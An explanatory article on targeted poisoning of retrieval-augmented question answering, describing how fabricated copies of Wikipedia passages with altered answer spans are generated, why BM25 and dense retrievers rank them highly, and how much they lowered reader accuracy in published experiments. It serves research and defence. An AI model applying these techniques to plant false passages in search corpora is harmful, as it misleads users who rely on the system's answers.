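# Targeted attacks on question answering: fabricated passages with altered answer spans

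## What the attack is and what kind of system it acts on

In a targeted attack on question answering, someone adds false passages to the texts that a system searches, in order to change its answers to particular questions. The attacker copies a true passage, changes only the words that answer the question, and adds the altered copy to the collection. The software and the original passage are unchanged, so the system now has two nearly identical passages with different answers.

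The attack works only on systems that look up information to answer questions. Such systems are common. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples, and companies also use such systems to answer questions from their internal documents.

### Retrieve, then read

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, an early neural system of this kind that answers factual questions from about five million Wikipedia articles. These articles are its corpus, the collection of texts it searches. A retriever ranks the texts by relevance to the question and returns the top k, which in DrQA is five articles. A reader then reads these and produces an answer. Later systems mostly retrieve passages, which are paragraph-sized pieces of the corpus, rather than whole articles.

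Retrievers come in two main types. One type matches words, as in DrQA, whose retriever counts the words and word pairs that a question shares with an article and gives rare words more weight. BM25, a standard ranking formula in search engines, refines the same idea. The other type, the dense retriever, turns the question Q and each passage T into vectors, f(Q) and g(T), and ranks passages by a similarity score sim(f(Q), g(T)), often the dot product. In both cases the score depends on the wording of the question and the passage, not on whether the passage is true.

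DrQA has an extractive reader, which copies its answer from the text. The reader scores each word position for how likely an answer is to start there and how likely one is to end there. It then picks the start and end whose scores have the highest product, with the end at most 15 positions after the start. It compares these products across all the retrieved paragraphs, so if two paragraphs contain different answers, it returns the one with the higher score.

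A generative reader writes its answer in its own words. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined such a reader to a searchable index of Wikipedia and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The reader in a RAG system is now usually a large language model, which also has parametric knowledge, meaning facts it learned in training and can state without reading any passage. A fabricated passage may therefore contradict the answer the model would have given unaided, and experiments are needed to determine which prevails. Search agents are language models that retrieve and read repeatedly, issuing their own searches over several steps and deciding when to stop.

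Chen and colleagues noted that older systems such as IBM's DeepQA drew on many sources and relied on the right answer appearing in several of them. Their own system used only Wikipedia, where the evidence might appear just once. This makes the task a demanding test of reading, but it also means that a single altered copy can equal the true evidence in number.

### SQuAD and one of its passages

Much of the evidence on altered answer spans comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and write up to five questions about each paragraph. For each question, the worker highlighted the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered it, which is called the answer span. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For the questions reserved for testing, at least two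 more workers marked the answer independently, so a question can have several accepted answers.

SQuAD began as a reading test, with the right paragraph supplied. Chen and colleagues made it harder by withholding the paragraph and giving the system all of Wikipedia to search. Workers wrote the questions with the paragraph in front of them, so the wording overlaps with it, even though the interface told them to use their own words and disabled copying. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives this overlap as one reason why BM25 beat its dense retriever on SQuAD but on none of the four other datasets it tried. The overlap helps an attacker because an altered copy of the paragraph also shares wording with the question.

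One SQuAD paragraph describes Super Bowl 50, the American football final of the 2015 season, and includes the words "The game was played on February 7, 2016, at Levi's Stadium". One question on this paragraph is "What venue did Super Bowl 50 take place in?", and the answer span is "Levi's Stadium". Suppose the corpus also contains a copy of the paragraph that changes only the venue, to Bank of America Stadium. The copy keeps every word that made the original relevant to the question. If the retriever returns both, the reader model receives two different stadium names, each where the answer should appear.

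A different copy keeps Levi's Stadium but moves the game to December 7, 2015. This passage is just as false, and the retriever may rank it just as high, but a reader that relies on it will still answer "Levi's Stadium" when asked about the venue. The false date affects a different question, "When did Super Bowl 50 take place?" *Structural analysis of an all-purpose question answering model* (2021) includes this question in an example and lists the span "February 7, 2016" from the original paragraph as the answer.

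A small change in the question can change which words an attacker has to alter. SQuAD also includes the question "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", and in the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, the marked answer is "Santa Clara, California". The fabricated passage with the wrong stadium still contains those words, so a reader could take the correct answer from it unless the attacker changes the city too.

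In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) tested this difference by using a language model to replace either the answer spans of SQuAD questions or other parts of the same passages. They found that replacing answer spans made the reader models lose about half of their correct answers, while the most damaging of the other replacements made them lose roughly a fifth.

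### How researchers measure the damage

Papers on these attacks often use five measures. Two evaluate answers, two evaluate retrieval, and the fifth, attack success rate, measures how often the attack succeeds.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | Percentage of questions whose answer equals an accepted answer word for word, ignoring punctuation and articles | "Levi's Stadium" counts; "Levi's Stadium, California" does not |
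| F1 | Word overlap with the closest accepted answer, averaged over questions | "February 2016" for "February 7, 2016" scores 0.8 |
| R@k | Percentage of questions with the true evidence among the top k passages | A true passage in second place counts towards R@5 but not R@1 |
| F@k | Percentage of questions with a fabricated answer to that question among the top k passages | The copy with the wrong stadium, in first place, counts towards F@1 and F@5 |
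| Attack success rate (ASR) | Percentage of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer | 60 such answers to 100 targeted questions give an ASR of 60% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's words that occur in the accepted answer) and recall (the share of the accepted answer's words that the system gave). In the example, precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. F1 exists because exact match is strict. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored human answers against each other, they got 77.0% exact match but 86.8% F1. The mismatches came mostly from extra or missing words rather than real disagreement.

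R@k and F@k can both be high, because the five retrieved passages can include both the true passage and its altered copy. The copy with the wrong date does not raise F@k for the question about the venue, because it contains no fabricated answer to that question.

Exact match works well for extractive readers but poorly for generative ones, because a language model may reply with a full sentence, which would fail the test even if it were correct. Zou and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful if the target answer occurs anywhere in the reply. They also judged the replies by reading them, and for every model the two success rates were within eight percentage points of each other, with the automatic rate usually higher. However, the automatic rule would also count a reply that mentions the Bank of America Stadium only to reject it. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) addresses this by requiring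 that the reply contain the target answer and not the true one, so success rates under the two rules are not directly comparable.

*PoisonedRAG* also reports an "F1-Score", but this measures how many of the planted texts the retriever returned, not the quality of the answers. Systems make mistakes even without an attacker, so a drop in accuracy is meaningful only when compared with accuracy on a clean corpus. With a clean corpus, the default system of Zou and colleagues correctly answered only 70% of their target questions from Natural Questions, another question answering dataset.

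### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in *MIRAGE* (2025) does not know the wording or topic of any question, or what the corpus contains, and so has to guess what people will ask. An attacker who knows the topic, say Super Bowl 50, can falsify many facts about the game in the hope that somebody asks about one of them. Only an attacker who knows the question can be sure which fact to change.

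Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, draw their main distinction between attacks on a fixed set of queries that the attacker knows beforehand and attacks that aim at an overall effect on unknown future queries. Here, a targeted attack adds fabricated passages made for particular questions known in advance. Untargeted pollution, which Pan and colleagues call "question-agnostic", adds fabricated passages made without knowledge of the questions. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, use "untargeted" differently, for deliberate attacks on a wide range of queries at once, and some of those attackers tune their texts on a sample of likely questions.

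An attacker can know a question without knowing where the corpus answers it. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker has the questions and writes a new document for each. The targeted attacker of Pan and colleagues has the question, the passage it came from and the exact position of the answer span, all of which SQuAD supplies. This is a generous assumption, because an outsider would first have to find the source passage, which is probably easy if the corpus is Wikipedia and may be impossible if it is a company's private archive.

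In what Zou and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and can adjust a text to make it as similar to the question as possible. This is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever. In their black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries. Copying a true passage is a natural choice here, since the original presumably already ranks well.

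Some attackers want any wrong answer, and a fall in exact match measures their success. Others want a target answer, a specific falsehood they have chosen, and for them the attack success rate is the better measure. Zou and colleagues give the example of a system that names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI, and more worrying ones in which it recommends a particular brand or reports that a healthy company faces bankruptcy. A target answer is harder to achieve. An attacker who wants the system to answer "Bank of America Stadium" fails if it names a third stadium or refuses to answer, though either result would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to prevent a correct answer.

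All these attackers need some way to add text to the corpus. They cannot delete or edit what is already there, and they do not touch the retriever or the reader. Zou and colleagues suggest routes including malicious edits to Wikipedia, websites set up for the purpose, and insiders with access to a company's documents. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. *ToxicRAG* more cautiously assumes write access and leaves open whether any given deployment grants it.

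### Two attacks that are easily confused with this one

An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data. The resulting falsehood or hidden behaviour is stored in the model's parameters and remains there regardless of what the corpus contains. Tran and colleagues describe such backdoors, in which a retriever or language model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. These attacks require influence over training, which is hard to get when the model comes from a large company. A fabricated passage requires no training and affects the system from the time it is indexed until someone removes it.

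The other related attack is indirect prompt injection, in which a retrieved text contains instructions to the language model, such as to ignore the user's question. A fabricated passage is an ordinary encyclopedic paragraph that names the wrong stadium and contains no instructions. The reader gives a wrong answer because it answers from the text, as it is supposed to. A filter that looks for hidden commands therefore won't detect the passage. Xu and colleagues note more generally that detecting injected prompts does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

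### Kinds of evidence

Formal analysis can establish how much a changed span alters a passage's retrieval score under a given scoring rule, but it cannot predict what a reader will do with the passage. Corpus experiments run the whole system with fabricated passages mixed into a large collection. They give the most direct estimate of the damage, though when an answer changes, it can be hard to tell whether retrieval or reading caused the change. Reading tests remove that ambiguity by giving every model or person the same passages, but they assume that the false passage has already reached the reader.

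Experiments with search agents address the newer question of whether a system that can search again will recover the correct answer. Tests of defences measure how much a countermeasure helps against the attacks the researchers tried, but an attacker who knows about the countermeasure may do better. Reports from deployed systems are the only evidence that false texts mislead real products. They rarely include a control group or a count of failed attempts, so it is hard to estimate from them how often an attack works.

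## How an answer span is replaced, and why the altered passage is retrieved and believed

An attacker can change a few answer spans by hand but needs a program to change thousands. *CONTRAQA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2021), an early version of their paper on injected misinformation, describes one such program, BART-FG. BART is an openly available language model trained to restore damaged text, and FG stands for "fake contexts generator". Text generators of the time could write realistic paragraphs, but it was hard to make them change only the key facts, so BART-FG starts from a true paragraph and replaces one phrase at a time.

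### Masking a phrase and filling the gap

BART-FG works through each sentence in four steps.

1. It lists the spans it could replace. In one version these are named entities, such as people, places and dates. In another they are grammatical phrases, which a parser finds by analysing the structure of the sentence.
2. It picks one span and puts a mask, or placeholder, in its position.
3. BART fills the gap with a phrase that differs from the original.
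4. The program repeats the process on the altered sentence. It makes three such edits per sentence when it works with phrases, and replaces every entity when it works with entities.

The program removes whole phrases to avoid meaningless cuts, so it takes out "Super Bowl 50" and never just "Bowl 50". It makes the edits one after another so that later ones can fit earlier ones. If it has changed "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", it may next change "California" to "Georgia". This doesn't always work. In one of its versions of the Super Bowl sentence, BART-FG put Bank of America Stadium, which is in Charlotte, North Carolina, in Denver, Colorado.

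To prepare BART for this job, Pan and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia with a task they first called gap constituency filling and later gap span filling. For sentence t of an article, the input and output are:

- **Input:** the first sentence of the article, sentence t − 1, sentence t with one span masked, and sentence t + 1.
- **Output:** the words of the masked span.

If sentence t says where Super Bowl 50 took place and the mask covers the stadium's name, the correct output is "Levi's Stadium". The first sentence supplies the topic, and the neighbouring sentences the local context. Nobody has to label any data, since the article contains the missing words.

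The training therefore rewards BART for restoring the true phrase. BART produces false phrases because it tends to generate plausible details when it lacks the right ones, and because the new phrase must differ from the old one. But a different phrase can still be true. "The home of the San Francisco 49ers," for example, refers to the same place as "Levi's Stadium." When the researchers paid people to alter paragraphs by hand, they told them not to use such paraphrases.

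A passage can be altered to give a false answer to the question and still contain the original answer span. One human writer changed a statement that Tesla worked every day to say that he worked "every day but Sunday". A reader model could still copy "every day" from the altered passage and score an exact match.

The only change needed to make BART-FG targeted is to mask the known answer span instead of one chosen without regard to the question. Shayne Longpre and co-authors used a simpler technique, entity substitution, which swaps the answer for another entity.

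### The chance of hitting an unknown answer

A targeted program, which knows the question, replaces the answer every time with a single edit, while random edits usually miss it. Suppose a sentence contains 12 separate spans, one of which is the answer, and a program replaces three different spans at random. The chance that it replaces the answer is 3/12, or 25%. If the program can pick the same span more than once, the chance is 1 − (11/12)³, or about 23%.

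An attacker who doesn't know the question can compensate by making more copies. If each copy independently has a 25% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. For *CONTRAQA*, Pan and colleagues made three copies of each paragraph by machine, which would give a 58% chance under these assumptions. Passing 95% would take 11 copies.

An attacker who does not care which question goes wrong has better odds. Suppose people ask five questions about the passage, each answered by a different one of the 12 spans. Three random edits then change 1.25 of the answers on average, and the chance of changing at least one is 84%. Random edits can therefore corrupt many answers across a collection of passages, even though they usually miss the answer to any particular question.

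In real sentences, grammatical phrases sit inside one another, so "Levi's Stadium" is also part of "at Levi's Stadium" and of a longer phrase that includes the Bay Area. If three of the 12 candidates contain the answer, three random edits hit at least one of them 62% of the time. But replacing a long phrase may delete the true answer without supplying a false one. Pan and colleagues note that most SQuAD answers are named entities, so a program that edits entities is more likely to change the answer than one that edits phrases of every kind.

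### Two conditions for a successful attack

Changing the answer is not enough if the system never retrieves the passage. Zou and colleagues express the whole task as an optimisation problem. An attacker has M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a target answer Rᵢ for each question. D is the original corpus and Γ is the set of fabricated passages, with N of them for each question. The attacker chooses Γ to maximise

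(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages that the retriever returns from the combined corpus, and LLM(...) is the answer the language model generates from them. The bracketed term is 1 if this answer is the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum divided by M is the attack success rate as a fraction.

Solving this directly is difficult, because a small change to a passage can affect both the ranking and the answer, and the attacker usually cannot inspect the language model. Zou and colleagues instead derive two conditions for each fabricated passage:

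- **Retrieval condition:** the passage must be among the top k for the target question.
- **Generation condition:** the language model must give the target answer when this passage is its only context.

Making a passage easy to retrieve can conflict with making it produce the target answer. A text that only repeats the question resembles it perfectly but contains no answer. When the researchers planted such texts, the retriever returned all of them, yet the system gave the target answer to only 3% of the questions from Natural Questions.

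*PoisonedRAG* calls both the retrieval and generation conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, since a passage that the model never receives cannot affect its answer. The generation condition is more of a sensible design rule. A passage that fails to persuade a model on its own might still change the answer when combined with others, and one that succeeds alone may fail when the true passage is also present. Zou and colleagues claim only that a passage that succeeds alone is more likely to succeed alongside others.

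To meet both conditions, each text combines a part for retrieval with a part that gives the false answer. An altered copy of a true passage already has both parts. Its unchanged words help it get retrieved for the question, and the changed span supplies the false answer.

The unchanged words in an altered passage may contradict the new answer, as when a copy places Bank of America Stadium in Santa Clara. Further edits could remove the inconsistency but might also remove words that help retrieval.

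### What a changed span does to a BM25 score

The BM25 formula allows a more exact argument about the retrieval condition. Although BM25 is decades old, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) still describes it as the dominant word-matching function in modern search. It often picks the candidates that a neural model then reorders. In the version used by Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, the score of passage T for question Q is

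score(Q, T) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, T) / [f(w, T) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |T| / L)]

The sum runs over the words w of the question. f(w, T) is the number of times w occurs in the passage T, |T| is the length of the passage and L is the average passage length in the corpus. The parameter k₁ controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long passages. IDF(w) gives rare words more weight and equals log(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). Here N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain w.

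If an attacker replaces words that do not occur in the question, every count f(w, T) stays the same. The IDF weights are also the same for the original and the copy, because they depend on the whole corpus. Only the length |T| can differ, so if the new span is as long as the old one, the two scores are identical.

The Super Bowl 50 paragraph has 124 words, and changing "Levi's Stadium" to "Bank of America Stadium" makes it 126. For the question "What venue did Super Bowl 50 take place in?", the matching words are "super" and "bowl", which each occur five times, and "50", which occurs twice. "Venue", "take" and "place" are not in the paragraph, so they add nothing to either version's score.

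The calculation below assumes an average length of 100 words, k₁ = 0.9, and b = 0.4. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for Indian knowledge systems, uses the same parameters with Pyserini, the Lucene-based toolkit that Pan and colleagues also used. Pyserini drops very common words and reduces others to their stems, which would change the lengths here but not the argument.

The table gives the value of the fraction in the formula for each matching word. The full score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the word's IDF. For simplicity, all the altered versions have 126 words.

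| Question word | Original | Only the stadium changed | First "Super Bowl 50" changed too | Every "Super Bowl" changed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| super | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0 |
| bowl | 0.835 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.670 | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.502 |

Changing only the stadium lowers the total score by 0.12% to 0.24%, whatever the IDF weights are. The copy will therefore rank immediately below the original unless another passage scores within that gap.

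Even this difference may disappear in practice. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) explain in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* that Lucene compresses the length of each document into a single byte, which allows only 256 values. Two passages that differ by a word or two can therefore have the same stored length, and hence the same score. The choice of BM25 formula hardly matters either, because in all eight variants they compared, a passage affects its own score only through its length and the number of times it contains each question word.

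If the altered and original passages have equal scores, something other than their content must decide their order. Lin and Yang (2018) report in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking* that Lucene by default breaks ties using an internal number that it assigns to each document when adding it to the index. When several processes build the index at once, this order can change from one build to the next, so the altered copy may rank above the original in one build and below it in another.

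The argument depends on the replaced words being absent from the question, which is not always the case. If someone asks "Which stadium hosted Super Bowl 50?", the word "stadium" is in both the question and the answer. It occurs only once in the paragraph, so changing "Levi's Stadium" to "Soldier Field" removes the word's entire contribution to the score, while changing it to "Bank of America Stadium" preserves that contribution. Changing it to "the Rose Bowl" would add a sixth "bowl" to the passage and almost certainly make the altered copy score higher than the original.

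There is no comparable guarantee with dense retrievers, because changing any word can move the passage's vector. A copy that shares nearly all its words with the original will probably have a vector close to the original's, but finding out how close requires running the model.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* pairs each training question with a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer, and trains the retriever to rank this passage lower. On Natural Questions, adding such passages raised the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages from 55.8% to 65.8%. An altered copy also scores well under BM25 and lacks the true answer, so this training might teach the retriever to reject it.

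This seems unlikely to work in general. Most passages of this kind from ordinary Wikipedia don't answer the question, while the altered copy appears to. The retriever also computes the question's vector from the question alone, without the correct answer as input. It can learn to match a question about a venue with passages that name one, but to prefer the correct venue it would need to have learned that fact too.

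### When every entity changes

Replacing every named entity in a passage is a stronger form of untargeted editing. If the answer is an entity, the program is certain to change it, whatever the question. In the hit calculation, it edits all 12 spans and so has a 100% chance of changing the answer, the same as the targeted program.

But the question usually identifies its subject by name, and the program may change that name too. In the Super Bowl example, "Super Bowl 50" links the passage to the question. If the program changes only the first occurrence, the contributions of "super" and "bowl" fall by about 4% and that of "50" by about 25%. If it changes every "Super Bowl", two of the three matching words disappear, and the copy must compete with every other passage that mentions the game. The effect depends partly on how often the passage repeats the name. A passage that named its subject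 only once would lose the link with a single edit.

The generation condition also becomes harder to meet. A passage that places a different final in a different stadium does not answer a question about Super Bowl 50, though a careless reader might accept it. The passage may even be true, since that final could have been played in that stadium. A targeted copy still names Super Bowl 50 but gives the wrong venue.

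Some systems would partly preserve the link between the question and the fabricated passage. *Dense Passage Retrieval* adds the Wikipedia article's title to the start of each passage, so a fabricated passage that keeps the title "Super Bowl 50" still contains those words no matter how many entities change in the body. The question may also match the passage through words that are not entities, such as "champion" or "anniversary", which the program does not change.

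This explanation is inferred from how the retriever and reader work, and Pan and colleagues did not test it separately. Their F@k figures combine whether an edit changed the answer with whether the passage still matched the question. An experimenter could separate the two by changing the answer in every copy and varying only whether the subject's name is kept.

### How a reader chooses between the two passages

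Once the retriever has returned both passages, an extractive reader has to choose between two spans in almost identical surroundings. The reader in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* does this with two scores. It first processes the question together with each passage, producing a vector for every word and one for the passage as a whole. From these it calculates:

- **Span score:** the product of the start and end probabilities, much as in DrQA.
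- **Passage selection score:** the probability that this passage, among all those retrieved, is the one to use.

The reader selects the passage with the highest selection score and copies the best span from it. It scores passages and spans by multiplying vectors by learned weights and normalising the results into probabilities. The true and altered passages have nearly the same words, so their scores should be close. But the reader returns only one answer, so if the altered passage's selection score is even a thousandth higher, it returns the altered answer, "Bank of America Stadium".

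The reader's weights come from training on one passage with the correct answer and 23 others for each question. Training raises the probability of the correct span and of the passage that contains it. This works well in a clean corpus, because a passage that seems to answer the question usually answers it correctly. But the training examples rarely require the reader to tell a true answer from a false one that matches the question equally well, so it can learn to recognise a good match without learning to make that distinction.

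Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, found that reader confidence can be misleading even without false passages. They studied models that choose among paragraphs as DrQA does. Ordinary training on single paragraphs does not make span scores comparable across paragraphs, because adding the same constant to the score of every span in a paragraph leaves the probabilities within that paragraph unchanged. A model can therefore score every span in one paragraph higher for no useful reason.

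These models also relied too heavily on whether an answer had the right type. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, one model assigned more confidence to "1,160,000", an area in square miles, than to the correct "1,100". For the question "Who was Warsz?", it ranked Marie Curie, who was named in a paragraph about people born in Warsaw, above the correct answer, a nobleman. Such a model might choose a stadium even from a passage about a different game. An altered copy is more likely to mislead it, because the false answer has both the right type and the right context.

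Clark and Gardner improved matters by training on several paragraphs at once, including some without an answer, and normalising the scores across all of them. The probability that an answer starts at word a of paragraph p becomes

exp(s_ap) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(s_ij)

where s_ij is the score of word i in paragraph j. This makes the scores comparable and helps the reader ignore irrelevant paragraphs. It does not help it reject a relevant paragraph with a false answer, because the scores still measure how well a span fits the question.

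The model also processes each paragraph independently before it normalises the scores, so it cannot detect that two paragraphs differ only in the stadium. A generative reader that receives all the passages together can compare them, though it may still choose the wrong one.

If an extractive reader were equally likely to choose its answer from the true passage or any altered copy, one copy would mislead it half the time, and j copies would mislead it in j/(j + 1) of cases, or 75% for three copies. Enough copies could also fill the top k and push out the true passage, leaving the reader with no correct span to choose. Real readers may be misled more or less often than these figures suggest, because the new span can fit its surroundings better or worse than the old one.

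To take truth into account when choosing an answer, Pan and colleagues had to add a separate detector of fabricated passages and combine its trust score with the reader's confidence.

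## The experiment that compared targeted and untargeted pollution

If targeted edits always change the answer and untargeted edits often miss it, an attacker who knows the questions should do more damage with fewer passages. Pan and colleagues tested this by polluting one corpus in several ways and testing models on the same questions with each version. They presented the final version of the study at a conference in November 2023. Those models are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest, but nobody seems to have made the comparison as directly since.

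### One corpus, polluted in five ways

The clean corpus has one million Wikipedia paragraphs, including the ones that SQuAD's questions are about. BM25 returns five passages per question, and a reader model copies an answer from them. The researchers tried five reader models: RoBERTa, SpanBERT, Longformer, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-V3. They then made five polluted versions of the corpus by adding fabricated passages without removing the true ones.

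| Version | How the passages were altered | Fabricated passages | Size relative to the clean corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Online workers rewrote important details | 2,023 | 0.2% |
| Entity | BART-FG replaced named entities | 18,233 | 1.8% |
| Phrase | BART-FG replaced grammatical phrases | 19,796 | 2.0% |
| Combined | All of the above together | 40,052 | 4.0% |
| Targeted | BART-FG replaced answer spans | 10,101 | 1.0% |

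The online workers did not see the questions. The researchers told them to change facts that people usually ask about, such as times, places and reasons, and to make at least one more edit than the paragraph had sentences. At least one edit had to rewrite half a sentence or more. In the researchers' example, Super Bowl 50 moves to the Mercedes-Benz Superdome in New Orleans and the San Francisco 49ers win it. The edited paragraph had to look realistic, so the instructions ruled out putting Levi's Stadium in "New York City, California".

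The percentages in the last column understate the pollution. The human version had about one altered copy for each paragraph that the test questions came from, the targeted version about five, the entity version nine and the combined version twenty. Fabricated passages therefore made up about half of the passages that could plausibly answer a test question in the human version, 83% in the targeted version and 90% in the entity version.

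This also means that the "untargeted" versions were partly targeted. Their makers did not use the questions, but they altered the paragraphs the questions were about. Someone who picked 18,233 of the million paragraphs at random would hit about 37 of those source paragraphs, or fewer than 2%. The experiment compares an attacker who knows the question with one who knows only which paragraph it will come from. An attacker who knew neither would presumably have done far less damage.

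### What happened to the answers

Averaged over the five readers, exact match fell by 7.7% in relative terms in the human version and by 53.2% in the targeted version. The most damaging untargeted version, the combined one, had four times as many fabricated passages as the targeted version but reduced exact match by about 22%. DeBERTa-V3 showed the same pattern.

| Corpus | EM | F1 | Relative fall in EM |
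|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.30 | 67.85 | – |
| Human | 58.16 | 64.82 | 6.6% |
| Phrase | 50.88 | 59.63 | 18.3% |
| Entity | 48.74 | 57.16 | 21.8% |
| Combined | 48.14 | 57.63 | 22.7% |
| Targeted | 29.52 | 38.80 | 52.6% |

Entity edits did slightly more damage than phrase edits, as one would expect when most of the answers are named entities.

In the targeted version, exact match falls by 53% and F1 by 43%. Exact match is the better measure here, because a false answer of the right type often shares words with the true one and so gets partial credit under F1 without being nearly right. For example, "Bank of America Stadium" has an F1 of 0.33 against "Levi's Stadium" because both contain "stadium".

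### Why targeting did so much more damage

The retrieval results show how often the true evidence (R@k) and fabricated answers (F@k) were among the top k passages.

| Corpus (BM25) | R@1 | R@5 | F@1 | F@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.46 | 75.97 | – | – |
| Human | 47.24 | 74.21 | 7.11 | 44.58 |
| Phrase | 30.21 | 49.50 | 23.64 | 46.54 |
| Entity | 28.30 | 48.88 | 21.33 | 48.79 |
| Combined | 25.67 | 45.60 | 26.53 | 53.45 |
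| Targeted | 15.04 | 45.70 | 46.60 | 72.86 |

With targeting, a passage with a false answer ranked first for 46.6% of the questions, compared with 21.3% with entity edits. The top five passages contained a false answer for almost three quarters of the questions with targeting, compared with about half with entity edits.

Pollution can lower a reader's accuracy by pushing the true passage out of the top five or by adding false answers to the passages the reader receives. Comparing the entity and targeted versions roughly separates these effects, because the true passage stayed in the top five about equally often in both, for 48.9% and 45.7% of questions. False answers were much more common in the targeted version, and exact match was 19 points lower. Most of the extra damage from targeting therefore seems to come from false answers rather than from the loss of true passages.

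Comparing the human and entity versions gives some idea of the other effect. The top five passages included a false answer about equally often, for 44.6% of questions in the human version and 48.8% in the entity version. But the human version had only one altered copy of each paragraph, which left room for the original. The true passage stayed in the top five for 74.2% of questions, compared with 48.9% in the entity version, and DeBERTa-V3 lost 4.1 points of exact match, compared with 13.6. This comparison isolates the effect less well, because the human copies also ranked lower. A human copy with a false answer ranked first for only 7.1% of questions, perhaps because the workers' long edits removed words that the questions contained.

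In the phrase version of untargeted pollution, DeBERTa-V3 answered 50.88% of the questions correctly, although the true evidence was in the top five passages for only 49.50%. Some of its correct answers must have come from other passages, most likely altered copies in which the edits had missed the answer. Untargeted pollution therefore does less damage than it otherwise would, because many of the copies that displace the original repeat its answer. The same effect probably helps the reader in the entity version, where exact match is almost equal to R@5. On the clean corpus, exact match was 14 points below R@5.

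In the targeted row, passages with false answers came first three times as often as the true passage. This is unexpected because BM25 should score a copy with a changed answer span almost exactly the same as the original, so with one copy per question, the two should come first about equally often. Several questions about a paragraph can share an answer, so a copy made for one question may also contain a false answer to another. Lucene's indexing order could also have favoured the copies when scores were tied. The published averages do not show which explanation is right.

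### Why the better retriever lost more

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with ColBERT-V2, then a leading dense retriever. Instead of turning a whole passage into one vector, ColBERT keeps a vector for every word or word piece, finds the best match in the passage for each part of the question, and adds up these matches:

score(Q, T) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · tⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector for part i of the question and tⱼ is the vector for part j of the passage. The researchers trained ColBERT further on SQuAD questions, with the right paragraph as the positive example and a random paragraph as the negative one. This trains ColBERT to find the right topic, but not to choose between two versions of the same paragraph.

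| Corpus (ColBERT-V2) | R@1 | R@5 | F@1 | F@5 | EM | Relative fall in EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.30 | 80.40 | – | – | 67.54 | – |
| Human | 41.95 | 75.91 | 11.07 | 43.71 | 59.02 | 12.6% |
| Phrase | 28.63 | 47.50 | 25.01 | 48.00 | 49.17 | 27.2% |
| Entity | 25.88 | 44.34 | 22.86 | 50.01 | 46.41 | 31.3% |
| Combined | 23.01 | 42.69 | 23.80 | 55.12 | 45.46 | 32.7% |
| Targeted | 16.90 | 40.09 | 47.27 | 74.56 | 28.93 | 57.2% |

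On the clean corpus, DeBERTa-V3 scored 5.2 points higher with ColBERT than with BM25. Under targeting, it scored 0.6 points lower with ColBERT (28.93 against 29.52). The ColBERT system lost more points mainly because it started with a higher score. The two systems finished almost level, so the targeted result is better described as the loss of ColBERT's whole advantage than as a special weakness. In the entity version, however, ColBERT finished 2.3 points behind BM25.

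Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate retriever finds more passages that look relevant but are false. This is plausible, but it can only be part of the explanation, because the differences in F@k are small. With targeted pollution, F@5 is 74.56 for ColBERT and 72.86 for BM25. In the combined version, ColBERT put a false answer first less often than BM25 did.

The two retrievers differed more on the true passages. Targeted pollution reduced ColBERT's R@5 from 80.40 to 40.09 and BM25's from 75.97 to 45.70. BM25 lowers the score of a copy that has lost one of the question's words, which helps to keep the original above it. A dense retriever such as ColBERT can still match a substituted phrase of similar meaning, so more of the altered copies may have stayed close enough to the original to compete for the top five places. Consistent with this explanation, the copies in the human version,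 which were the most heavily rewritten, pushed the original out of first place more often with ColBERT than with BM25.

One pair of retrievers is weak evidence that accuracy generally makes retrievers fragile. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attacked nine dense retrievers with passages optimised to rank highly, and found that some were much more vulnerable than others. They linked the differences to the similarity measure and to how tightly a model clusters its vectors. Models that use the dot product, which favours long vectors, were more vulnerable than models that use cosine similarity, which ignores length. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) also reports that resistance to added passages varies substantially between retrievers and datasets. Both papers used optimised text, so their rankings of retrievers may not apply to attacks that use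 lightly altered copies of passages.

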